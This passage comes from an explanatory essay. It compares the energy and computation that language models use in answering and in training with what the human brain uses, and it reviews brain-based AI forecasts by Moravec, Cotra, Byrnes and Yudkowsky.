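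### Short answers and long reasoning

Energy per word leaves out how many words a model writes. Many recent models write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Chung and colleagues measured Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 chip, using ordinary chat requests with reasoning turned off and graduate-level science questions with reasoning turned on.

| | Conversation | Problem solving |
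|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at that batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |
| Time in which a 20-watt brain uses as much | 5 seconds | 110 seconds |

The model wrote 11 times as many tokens when it reasoned, and each token took twice as much energy. The energy per token rose because long chains of reasoning leave room for fewer users in each batch. The model stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far (the KV cache), and these fill the chip's memory. Averaged over all the language models in the study, a conversational response took 184 joules and a reasoned one 4,625, which a brain uses in about 9 seconds and 4 minutes respectively.

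At two tokens a word, the 627-token response is about 310 words long. A person would need a minute and a half just to say it aloud, and would use about 1,900 joules, 20 times as much as the model. Answering one of the science questions in under two minutes would be very fast for a graduate student, so the model probably uses less energy on those questions too.

These measurements somewhat understate the models' energy use, because they cover only the GPUs (the chips that run the model) in the most efficient settings the researchers found. Companies also have to power the rest of the server, keep spare machines ready and cool the building. According to *TokWatt*, Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps, and the active AI chips accounted for 58% of that. Adding the same proportion of overhead to Qwen's 95 joules gives about 160 joules.

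Even that is far less than commercial chatbots seem to use. *TokWatt* combines seven estimates into a typical figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99. Altman's figure is one of the seven, so its match with the typical figure is not independent confirmation. The rest of the gap probably comes from larger models and emptier batches. *TokWatt* defines a short answer as 250 to 500 tokens, which a person could say in 40 to 75 seconds. A brain uses 0.34 watt-hours in 61 seconds, so on these figures a commercial chatbot uses about as much energy as a person's brain does while speaking the same answer.

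Altman's claim therefore holds for ordinary questions, but by a narrower margin than the laboratory measurements suggest. The margin widens if the person has to look something up, think before speaking, or write the answer, which takes longer than saying it. Even the fast typist mentioned earlier, at 120 words a minute, uses 10 joules per word.

The comparison is closer for hard problems. *TokWatt* gives 4.7 watt-hours for a reasoned answer, which a brain uses in 14 minutes, but the range is 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. Yang and Armour report direct measurements on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPUs running models that scored above 80% used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, during which a brain uses 60 watt-hours. The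 brain of a student who solves all 15 therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and that of a student who solves five uses 12, both within the range for the models.

Energy use varies so much between models that it is misleading to talk about the energy use of "AI" in general. In one of Yang and Armour's comparisons, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning turned on used 1,307 watt-hours and scored 77.6 across seven tests, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning used 49 watt-hours and scored 79.5. Turning on reasoning in the same model multiplied its energy use by 3.7 on average. The typical gain was 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 models and settings tested scored lower with reasoning on, often because they reached their length limit before giving an answer.

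### Tasks that take hours

AI companies increasingly sell agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *TokWatt* puts one task delegated to a coding agent at 150 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in seven and a half hours. The agent therefore uses less energy than a programmer's brain if the task would take the programmer two working days, but several times more if it would take an hour. If we count the programmer's whole body at 100 watts, the break-even point falls to an hour and a half.

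The 150 watt-hour figure comes from a single source, so it is weak evidence. *TokWatt* also gives 2,150 watt-hours for a developer's full day of work with coding agents, based on two estimates. The developer's brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. To match the brain's energy per unit of work, the agents would have to produce about 13 times as much useful work as the developer would have done alone.

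Failed attempts and extra steps raise an agent's energy use in ways that a cost per token doesn't show. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) compared a fixed sequence of model calls with an agent that could plan and use tools. In 40 of 41 comparisons, the agent would have used more energy per success even if it had succeeded every time, because it made more calls. In another case, though, only the agent achieved any of the goals. Using more energy may therefore be worthwhile when the alternative fails, and the same is true when we compare a model with a person.

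*TokWatt* points out that 24 watt-hours per person per day, across a billion people, is a constant draw of one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. If each person got ten short chat answers a day, the draw would be about a seventh of that. If each person delegated one coding task a day, it would be more than six gigawatts. Those people's brains draw 20 gigawatts.

Energy use is a poor guide to what an AI system or a person costs. For one steady workload, Yang and Armour put the price of the GPUs at $24,000 to $34,000 and their electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year, excluding cooling and the rest of the computer. Likewise, an employer pays a worker far more in wages than the worker spends on food. Prices have been falling, and forecasting them requires more than the energy used per answer.

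### Operations per word

A machine could use less energy per word than a brain by using less energy per operation or by performing fewer operations. Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy per operation. He multiplied the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second, then divided by 20 watts to get 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed manage fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, although some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach that level. He accepts that treating a synaptic event as one multiplication is crude. Still, if chips generally use at least as much energy per operation as the brain, language models must be saving energy by performing fewer operations per word.

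We can check this by counting. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and run only a few groups at a time, which is how they avoid running the whole network for each token. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

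2 × 49 billion = about 10^11 FLOP per token

A person speaking 200 words a minute would produce 400 tokens a minute, or 6.7 a second. To keep up, the model needs:

6.7 tokens per second × 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token = 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s

That is about 1,500 times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would more likely than not be enough to match the whole brain.

The saving in energy is much smaller than the saving in operations. In the reasoning test, Qwen 3 32B performed about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each of its 7,035 tokens, or 4.5 × 10^14 in all. If a brain computes at 10^15 FLOP/s, it would do that much computing in less than half a second, but the GPU used as much energy as a brain uses in 110 seconds. The chip performed about 2 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, while a brain performs about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per joule at Meier's rate, roughly 240 times as many.

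FLOP per token is also only a rough guide to energy. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy from the number of parameters and gets 0.37 joules per output token for a 120-billion-parameter model. Yang and Armour measured real models and found that the number of active parameters was a weak predictor of energy use, and that the number of tokens a model writes was a better one.

The 1,500-fold gap leaves out several things a working system needs, including the computation for long texts. For each new token, a typical model processes the stored results for all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the average energy per token therefore depends on how much the model reads as well as how much it writes. When Yang and Armour let models write very long answers, the last tokens took two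 to five times as much energy as the first.

Hidden reasoning and retries also add operations. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one needs 11 times as many FLOP per word of output, and an agent that fails twice before it succeeds roughly triples that number. Together these reduce the 1,500-fold gap to about 45-fold. But people also think silently and make false starts, so a fair comparison would count this work for both.

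The comparison's most important omission is everything the model can't do. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is meant to cover all the brain's abilities, including seeing, moving a body and learning from what just happened. Someone in conversation is doing most of these at once. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while many that people find easy are extremely hard for machines. If talking accounted for 1% of the brain's computing, the fair comparison would be with 10^13 FLOP/s, and the gap would be a factor of about 15 rather than 1,500. Nobody knows the right percentage. The calculation is good evidence that producing fluent, knowledgeable text takes far less computation than a whole brain performs, but weak evidence about how much computation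 other human abilities need.

### The case for copying the brain

Many researchers think AI will need to become more like the brain to become efficient. Toyoizumi and colleagues look for useful principles in how the brain is laid out, how its cells signal and how it learns. They suggest that the brain may save energy during active work by using its background activity well while it rests. They don't recommend copying biology for its own sake. Much of their case concerns the energy needed to learn and adapt over a lifetime, which figures per answer don't include.

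Others want to change the hardware. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that borrow features of neurons. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, computes and communicates with brief spikes, which reduces its power consumption. SpiNNcloud's machines simulate neurons on many cores that don't have to be synchronized. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* contrasts such designs with GPUs, which multiply large, dense tables of numbers. It cites a study by Boahen in which the energy use of hardware like GPUs grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the brain's grows only in proportion to that number. If that pattern holds, the brain's advantage would increase with the size of the network. But models divided into experts, like Mistral's, already depart from the pattern to some extent, because they don't use most of their weights for any given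 token.

The philosopher Chirimuuta argues that computing that doesn't depend on particular hardware is inherently wasteful. Her example is signalling with a forearm. If the code allows only "up" and "down", each signal carries one bit. Using the angle of the arm lets each signal carry much more, but makes the code hard to transfer to a candle or a flag. Digital computers use the two-position kind of code. They ignore most of what their materials can do, and they use extra energy, on fans for instance, to keep the ignored properties from interfering.

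Chirimuuta thinks brains could not have evolved to be this wasteful. Living cells had to use whatever chemistry they had, so the brain's abilities probably depend on its molecules as well as its electrical signals. A digital machine would have to simulate that chemistry, which would take enormous resources. She concludes that digital hardware cannot feasibly support human-like general intelligence, by which she means the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding.

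Her argument about the arm is sound, and engineers have found that analog circuits can do some computations with much less energy than digital ones when precision doesn't matter much. But her argument covers only how much information a piece of material can carry, and the energy a task takes also depends on the number of steps. A computer sorting a thousand numbers uses its transistors wastefully by her standard, yet it uses hundreds of millions of times less energy than a person doing the same task. A programmable machine can run any short procedure someone finds, though one drawback of being programmable is the waste she describes.

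The measurements are compatible with Chirimuuta's argument, which is about machines that work as the brain does. She allows that today's networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that we might call intelligence. But the measurements do count against the broader view that AI must copy the brain to be efficient. Ordinary GPUs running networks that only loosely resemble the brain already write text for about the same energy as a person, or less. To replace GPUs for that kind of work, a neuromorphic chip would have to use fewer joules per answer than a GPU serving a full batch of users, and a low power draw alone wouldn't show that it did.

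Although his figures favour the machines, Olin-Ammentorp still thinks engineers should borrow from biology. He expects little from attempts to make multiplication more efficient, since chip companies are already working hard on that. He sees more promise in putting dense, inexpensive memory next to the computing circuits, in systems that learn while they work, and in avoiding conversions between analog and digital signals. These would matter most outside data centres. A robot can't spread the work of loading its weights across many users, and it often has to react immediately to something new.

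## What AI systems cost to train next to people

Altman left training out of his comparison, although he noted in the same answer that a person takes 20 years of food to train. Leaving it out favours AI, because people learn from far fewer words than a leading language model is trained on, and use far less energy. Including training can therefore reverse the result.

### Operations and energy

A rough figure for the operations in a human upbringing is the brain's rate multiplied by the time. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^9 seconds, which is about 32 years:

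10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the human total. It also estimates that the training used 246 million hours of H100 time. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so that much time would allow almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP, but chips rarely work at their peak during training.

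The factor of 500 is only as reliable as the estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's mechanistic method gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and across that range Grok 4's training took between 5 and 50,000 times as many operations as a person's. If the brain's work required 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thought unlikely, training a person would take more operations than training Grok 4 did.

Energy is easier to measure. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 25 years of life use:

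100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year = about 22 megawatt-hours

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use because a child may need the whole body to gather experience. He finds that a person uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

To estimate the energy used to train Grok 4, Epoch started with the H100 chip's maximum draw of 700 watts. It multiplied this by 2.03 to cover the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips draw less than their maximum on average. Over 246 million chip-hours, this comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as the bodies of 14,000 people use in their first 25 years. If we count only the brain, which uses 20 watts, the same energy would be enough for 70,000 people.

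Both totals leave out some energy use. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies. The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. If xAI's computing followed the same pattern, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours. The human figure leaves out the energy that parents and teachers use, but it also covers 25 years of walking, playing and eventually working, none of which a training run does.

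Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the gap to how the two systems learn. A brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, whereas standard training of a language model adjusts all its weights, using all the available data. He says nobody has yet found an equally effective method for large models that updates only selected weights.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a model, as it is of running one. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. Electricity accounted for $25 million to $62 million of that, or at most about an eighth, at Epoch's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

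### Words heard and tokens read

According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The paper calls this a difference of three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give nearly five. Assuming two tokens per word, Llama 3's training data contained 7.5 trillion words, 75,000 times the teenager's total. A person encountering words at the teenager's rate would need almost a million years to reach that number.

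A child also sees, touches and moves, and the word count includes none of this. The cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, or about 4 × 10^17 bits over 13 years of 16-hour days. That is over a thousand times as much as 15 trillion tokens hold, even at a generous 20 bits each. Most of this visual data is repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so the bit count greatly overstates how much there is to learn from it. We can be confident that children need far fewer words than current models, but not that they need less experience of every kind.

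### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from the amount of text a child might encounter. Models may train on at most 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in its Strict-Small track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition with full results. The organisers supplied a 100-million-word collection, although entrants could use their own. About 29% of it was transcripts of speech to children and 26% was children's stories. Most of the rest came from film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversations. Models could make at most about ten passes through their training text.

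One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests cover reading comprehension, world knowledge and keeping track of which objects are in which box. The organisers also scored how closely the models resembled people, for example by checking whether people spent longer reading the words that a model had rated as unlikely.

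| Track | Score | Best of the organisers' baselines | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 100 million words | Language tasks | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| | Likeness to people | 26.5 | 20.4 |
| | Average of the two for one model | 43.5 | 36.6 |
| Strict-Small, 10 million words | Language tasks | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| | Likeness to people | 19.8 | 31.5 |
| | Average of the two for one model | 37.4 | 42.3 |

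The baselines included versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design, and no entry in the Strict track beat the best baseline. The best results came from changes to the models' design or to what they learned to predict. Many teams tried presenting simple text before harder text, as one might with a child, but this helped less.

The models did best at grammar. Some in the Strict track came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but they fell short of both that model and people on comprehension. In one workshop paper, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker broke the unwritten rules of conversation. The organisers found that their models couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that make this possible developed only after training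 on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set out the rules for a fourth challenge, with a workshop in late October 2026. The challenge keeps the limits on training words and adds a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. On 6 May, the best English BLiMP score on the Strict leaderboard was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). For the 10-million-word track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports July scores of 65% and 72% for two of the organisers' baselines and 71% for its own model, which has only 12 million weights. All three scored between 49% and 51% on a test of basic world knowledge, on which guessing would score 50%.

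Even with the same number of words, the models don't learn quite as children do. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that a child hears each sentence once, while a model may go through its text ten times. The organisers of the first two challenges set no limit on these repeats, reasoning that people can go back to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues say the organisers gave no evidence that this works like rereading. The text also differs from what children hear. Only about 10% of the words used to train the 2024 winner were speech to children. Models trained on more realistic text generally do worse than people on grammar tests, and replacing ordinary text with speech to children has had mixed effects.

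Adding images to the training data hasn't closed the gap so far. No entry in the challenge's image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, and the organisers dropped the separate track in 2026. An award-winning paper at the 2025 workshop did describe image-and-text models that beat the baselines. The organisers think the image data they supplied may have held models back, so the failed entries are weak evidence that visual experience doesn't help.

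BabyLM models use far less computation than a child. The main Strict baseline has about 120 million weights and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running a model:

120 million weights × 1.6 billion tokens × 6 = about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

Thirteen years at 10^15 FLOP/s is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 350,000 times as much. Choshen and colleagues do not limit computing power, partly because some estimates suggest that entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. The results therefore don't show that a network needs more computation than a person to learn grammar from 100 million words. Nobody has yet found a way to get a child's understanding out of that much text, and it isn't clear that more computation alone would do it. In 2024, models that used more computation tended to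 score higher, but after the organisers limited repeated reading in 2025, they found no strong relationship between computation and score in either text-only track.

### Faster by the clock

Sandberg compared only time when he remarked that a network can learn to recognise objects in a week, months faster than a baby. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took about a week to train, but it learned from roughly 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. To give a baby as many labels in a year, an adult would have to name an object every 13 seconds for 12 hours a day.

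Babies don't get anything like that, and they can often recognise a new kind of object after seeing one or two examples. The network finished sooner because a computer can go through photographs much faster than a child can encounter objects. Sandberg is therefore right about learning time, but his observation is no reason to expect machines to need less data.

### Whether evolution counts as training

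A baby is born with a nervous system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Some people regard this as the human equivalent of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model reads most of its text. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI's computing needs included one estimate based on a human lifetime and another based on evolution. Including evolution makes the human total much larger. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10^24 FLOP each, their brains alone would account for up to 10^35 FLOP, or 200 million times as much as Grok 4's training.

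A child inherits only what a genome can hold. Zheng and Meister put the upper limit at 0.8 gigabytes, while recording the strength of every synapse would take 50 terabytes, about 60,000 times as much. Even a model with 50 billion 8-bit weights takes up 50 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't contain a list of trained connection strengths. It can specify how the brain grows, which regions connect to which, and the rules by which synapses change. In AI, the closest equivalent is the design of the network and its learning algorithm, which developers write in a few megabytes of code or less.

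A small inheritance can still be very valuable. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so a genome can supply useful skills with almost no learning. A good learning rule might be short but take an enormous search to find, and such a rule could be why children learn language from so few words. We can't infer from evolution's computing power how hard it would be for engineers to find the same rule, because engineers, unlike evolution, can reason about designs.

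Language is a useful test of how much people inherit. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the rules of grammar unless they are born with constraints on what those rules can be. A network has no grammar built in, so any rule it learns from 100 million words can be learned without such constraints. BabyLM's grammar scores therefore weaken Chomsky's argument somewhat. Bazin and colleagues stay neutral on the wider dispute, but the shortfall they describe could mean that children have something the networks lack.

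Counting evolution only on the human side would also be inconsistent, because the engineers who designed Grok 4 and the people who wrote its training text had evolved brains too. A fair comparison can set one lifetime against one training run, or include everything that led up to each, but it shouldn't mix the two methods.

### Sharing the cost among copies

Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the weights onto thousands of machines for very little money, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning because nobody can copy an adult's knowledge into a newborn.

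The energy used to train a model is small per answer if enough people use it. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day for a year, the 310 gigawatt-hours used to train Grok 4 would add 0.085 watt-hours to each answer, a quarter of Altman's figure for a ChatGPT query. With a hundredth as many messages, training would add 8.5 watt-hours to each answer, far more than answering the question uses. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

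We can also divide the training energy by the number of people whose work a model does. Raising a person takes 22 megawatt-hours, so the final training run breaks even if the model does the work of 14,000 people. But a person might work for 40 years, while a company might replace its model after one. If each replacement took as much energy to train, the model would have to do the work of 560,000 people to break even. That is still a small number for a successful product, but current models can't do all of anyone's job, and people would still need food even if a model did their work.

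Dividing the training cost among a model's copies makes sense when estimating the energy used per answer. It would mislead someone forecasting when AI will first reach a certain ability, because the developer must pay for the whole training run before there is a model to copy.

The ratio of training computation to running computation is also much higher for AI than for people. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners of the contest about Cannell's claims, notes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training takes several hundred million times the computation of a year's work. The ratio is also very large for current models. A model like Mistral Large 4, talking nonstop at a person's speed, would take about 25 million years to use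 as many operations as Grok 4's training did.

One explanation for the difference, which Byrnes credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a network the size of a brain would ideally train on millions of years of experience, but our ancestors would have died long before finishing. Experiments on language models support part of this, since larger models generally need more data to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Byrnes thinks it explains only some of the difference. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for the argument, and says that people's skills often level off with practice, which doesn't fit well with needing millions more years.

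### Pooling what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that copying gives digital systems an advantage in learning as well as in cost. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each train on different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and the system averages these changes and applies them to every copy, so each copy benefits from the data used to train the others.

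This works because the copies have the same weights and run on hardware that uses them identically. Two brains are wired differently, so the strength of a synapse in one would be useless in the other. People must pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration, which is very slow. A model with 50 billion 8-bit weights contains 4 × 10^11 bits. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second, a person would need almost 1,300 years to communicate that many.

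Hinton also notes that hardware must be precise to run every copy of a model identically, and that this precision takes energy. A brain can use little power by exploiting the individual properties of its own cells, but its knowledge is lost when it dies. Chirimuuta makes a similar point about the wastefulness of computing that doesn't depend on particular hardware, but Hinton adds that the extra energy lets knowledge outlast any one machine.

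Pooling greatly shortens training time and lets companies train on trillions of tokens in months. But it doesn't reduce the number of examples the system needs, because the copies still have to process all of them. The copies that serve customers generally don't pool what they learn, since their weights stay fixed until the company trains the model again. Hinton's argument is strongest for a future system that keeps learning while it works. If the lessons combined well, a thousand copies could each do a different job for a year and share a thousand years of experience.

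### Byrnes's case for a brain-like learner

If the brain's way of learning needs far fewer resources than current training, a machine that learned in a similar way might need fewer too. In January 2023, Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that somebody already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

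Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit. Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes lowers the top of that range to 10^14 because he thinks the evidence favours 10^14 synapses rather than 10^15. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these spikes, and Byrnes uses 1. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 can perform.

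Byrnes calls his limit of 10^14 very conservative because a machine needn't imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He thinks running the brain's learning algorithm directly could likewise take about 100 times less computation than simulating neurons, but he doesn't justify that number. Even before this saving, his limit is ten times lower than Carlsmith's central estimate, so it depends on taking the lower figure wherever the neuroscience is uncertain.

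Memory is a weaker part of his case. He first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, holds 100 times as much of that knowledge as any person. If GPT-3 could fit into 100 gigabytes, that tenth of the cortex would hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. The graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read all 10 gigabytes 100 times.

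In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and he now felt comfortable only with a limit of 100 gigabytes. He also said he had confused the information a brain has usefully stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up, and it can discard most only afterwards. He kept his original probabilities because he expects a working AI would rarely need the unlikely ideas. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would take five cards or much slower storage.

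Cannell objected that memory and computation trade off, so a machine that compressed a brain's knowledge would need more operations to use it. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, mainly because of memory. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still seems to use a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas do for a comparable thought. He assumed that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10^11 FLOP. But GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and at six operations per weight the passes take about 10^12 FLOP. This reduces the advantage to a factor of three, which is hardly an advantage in so rough a comparison.

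Another reply argued that the brain's sparse wiring raises the requirement from 10^14 to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, but graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense tables of numbers. A dense table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, which the card would still have to multiply. A single mind also can't batch its requests with those of other users. Reading 10^14 synapses once a second at one byte each would take 100 RTX 4090s. A computer engineer in the same discussion estimated 68 terabytes of synaptic strengths and about 960 data-centre chips, costing perhaps $50 million.

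These are serious objections to running a brain's network on a gaming computer. They are weaker against Byrnes's claim, because he expects programmers to replace groups of neurons with something better suited to the chip. For instance, he suggests that a program could represent a pattern of active neurons by a serial number. We can't tell whether that would work for the whole algorithm, because nobody knows what the algorithm is.

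If Byrnes is right, training would also take little computation. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of what Grok 4's training took. A thousand RTX 4090s could do that much in nine days if the work divided perfectly among them, but it wouldn't for a learner that has to try things and wait for the results. Byrnes's largest doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with brute force. Current training runs fit that description, and his estimate doesn't cover how long it will take to find an alternative.

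## Forecasts built on the brain and how they fared

Byrnes estimated how much hardware a brain-like AI would need, but not when anyone will build one. Other forecasters have predicted dates for AI by estimating how much computation the brain does, assuming that AI needs that amount or some multiple of it, and working out when developers will be able to afford it.

If the computation developers can afford grows by the same factor every year, the last step is a division:

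years to wait = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ orders of magnitude gained each year

Krauss got his 120 years from a version of this calculation, dividing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude by a gain of one order of magnitude per decade. He compared watts rather than FLOP and assumed that only the efficiency of computers would improve.

### Moravec's forecast for 2010

Hans Moravec made an early and well-known forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. By extending a graph of computing power over time, he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected strong AI (machines with human-level general intelligence) around the same time.

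The hardware arrived early, but nobody had strong AI in 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, and IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, in 2008. A footnote in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates Moravec's 10^13 machine to 2008, which is several years too late.

Even if Moravec's figure for the brain was a hundred times too low, that wouldn't explain why his forecast failed, because a supercomputer fast enough for the higher figure also existed by 2010. A more important problem is that he estimated the computing power needed to run an AI and left out the computation needed to train it. A machine that only matches the brain's speed needs 30 years to do as much computing as a brain does in its first 30 years. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have taken a machine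 running at the speed Moravec estimated more than 300 years. Programmers in 2010 also didn't know what program to run on such a machine, and they couldn't have worked that out from a graph of computing power.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated training compute, which Moravec had left out. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept", reasoning that whatever amount of computation trained the brain must be enough to train a general intelligence. There is no single obvious way to estimate that amount, so she estimated it in six ways.

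| Anchor | What training has to match | Cotra's median for 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's work while a person grows up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
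| Long horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The horizon is how long a network must act before it can tell whether it did well. Someone learning to catch a ball finds out within a second, but someone learning to run a company may have to wait years. The training compute is roughly:

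FLOP per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes about a thousand times more compute. Even the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP amounts to 300 million years of experience at 10^15 FLOP/s.

The lifetime anchor starts from about 10^24 FLOP for a human upbringing. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand or more, partly to allow for what evolution builds into a newborn brain.

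The evolution anchor is far larger, with a median of 10^41 FLOP. Spread over 500 million years, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, the equivalent of six billion human brains. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that this anchor counts only nematodes, worms so numerous that including other animals would barely change the total. He gives that total as 10^45 FLOP rather than Cotra's median of 10^41.

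The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Averaging the exponents by weight gives about 10^34.6 FLOP, nearly twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 needed.

Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress (the fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance). According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the report, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Later in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

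### How much computing power AI needs depends on what people know

Yudkowsky published his objection in 2021 as an invented dialogue in which a character with his name argues with a fictional Moravec and others, so only that character's lines are evidence of what Yudkowsky thinks.

His character says that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI becomes possible at the first time t when:

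C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the available computing power, K is knowledge, and R is the computing power that AI requires given that knowledge. People can graph C and extrapolate it. K is much harder to measure, and he says "we know almost nothing" about R. If even one of the three is unknown, the forecast is unreliable.

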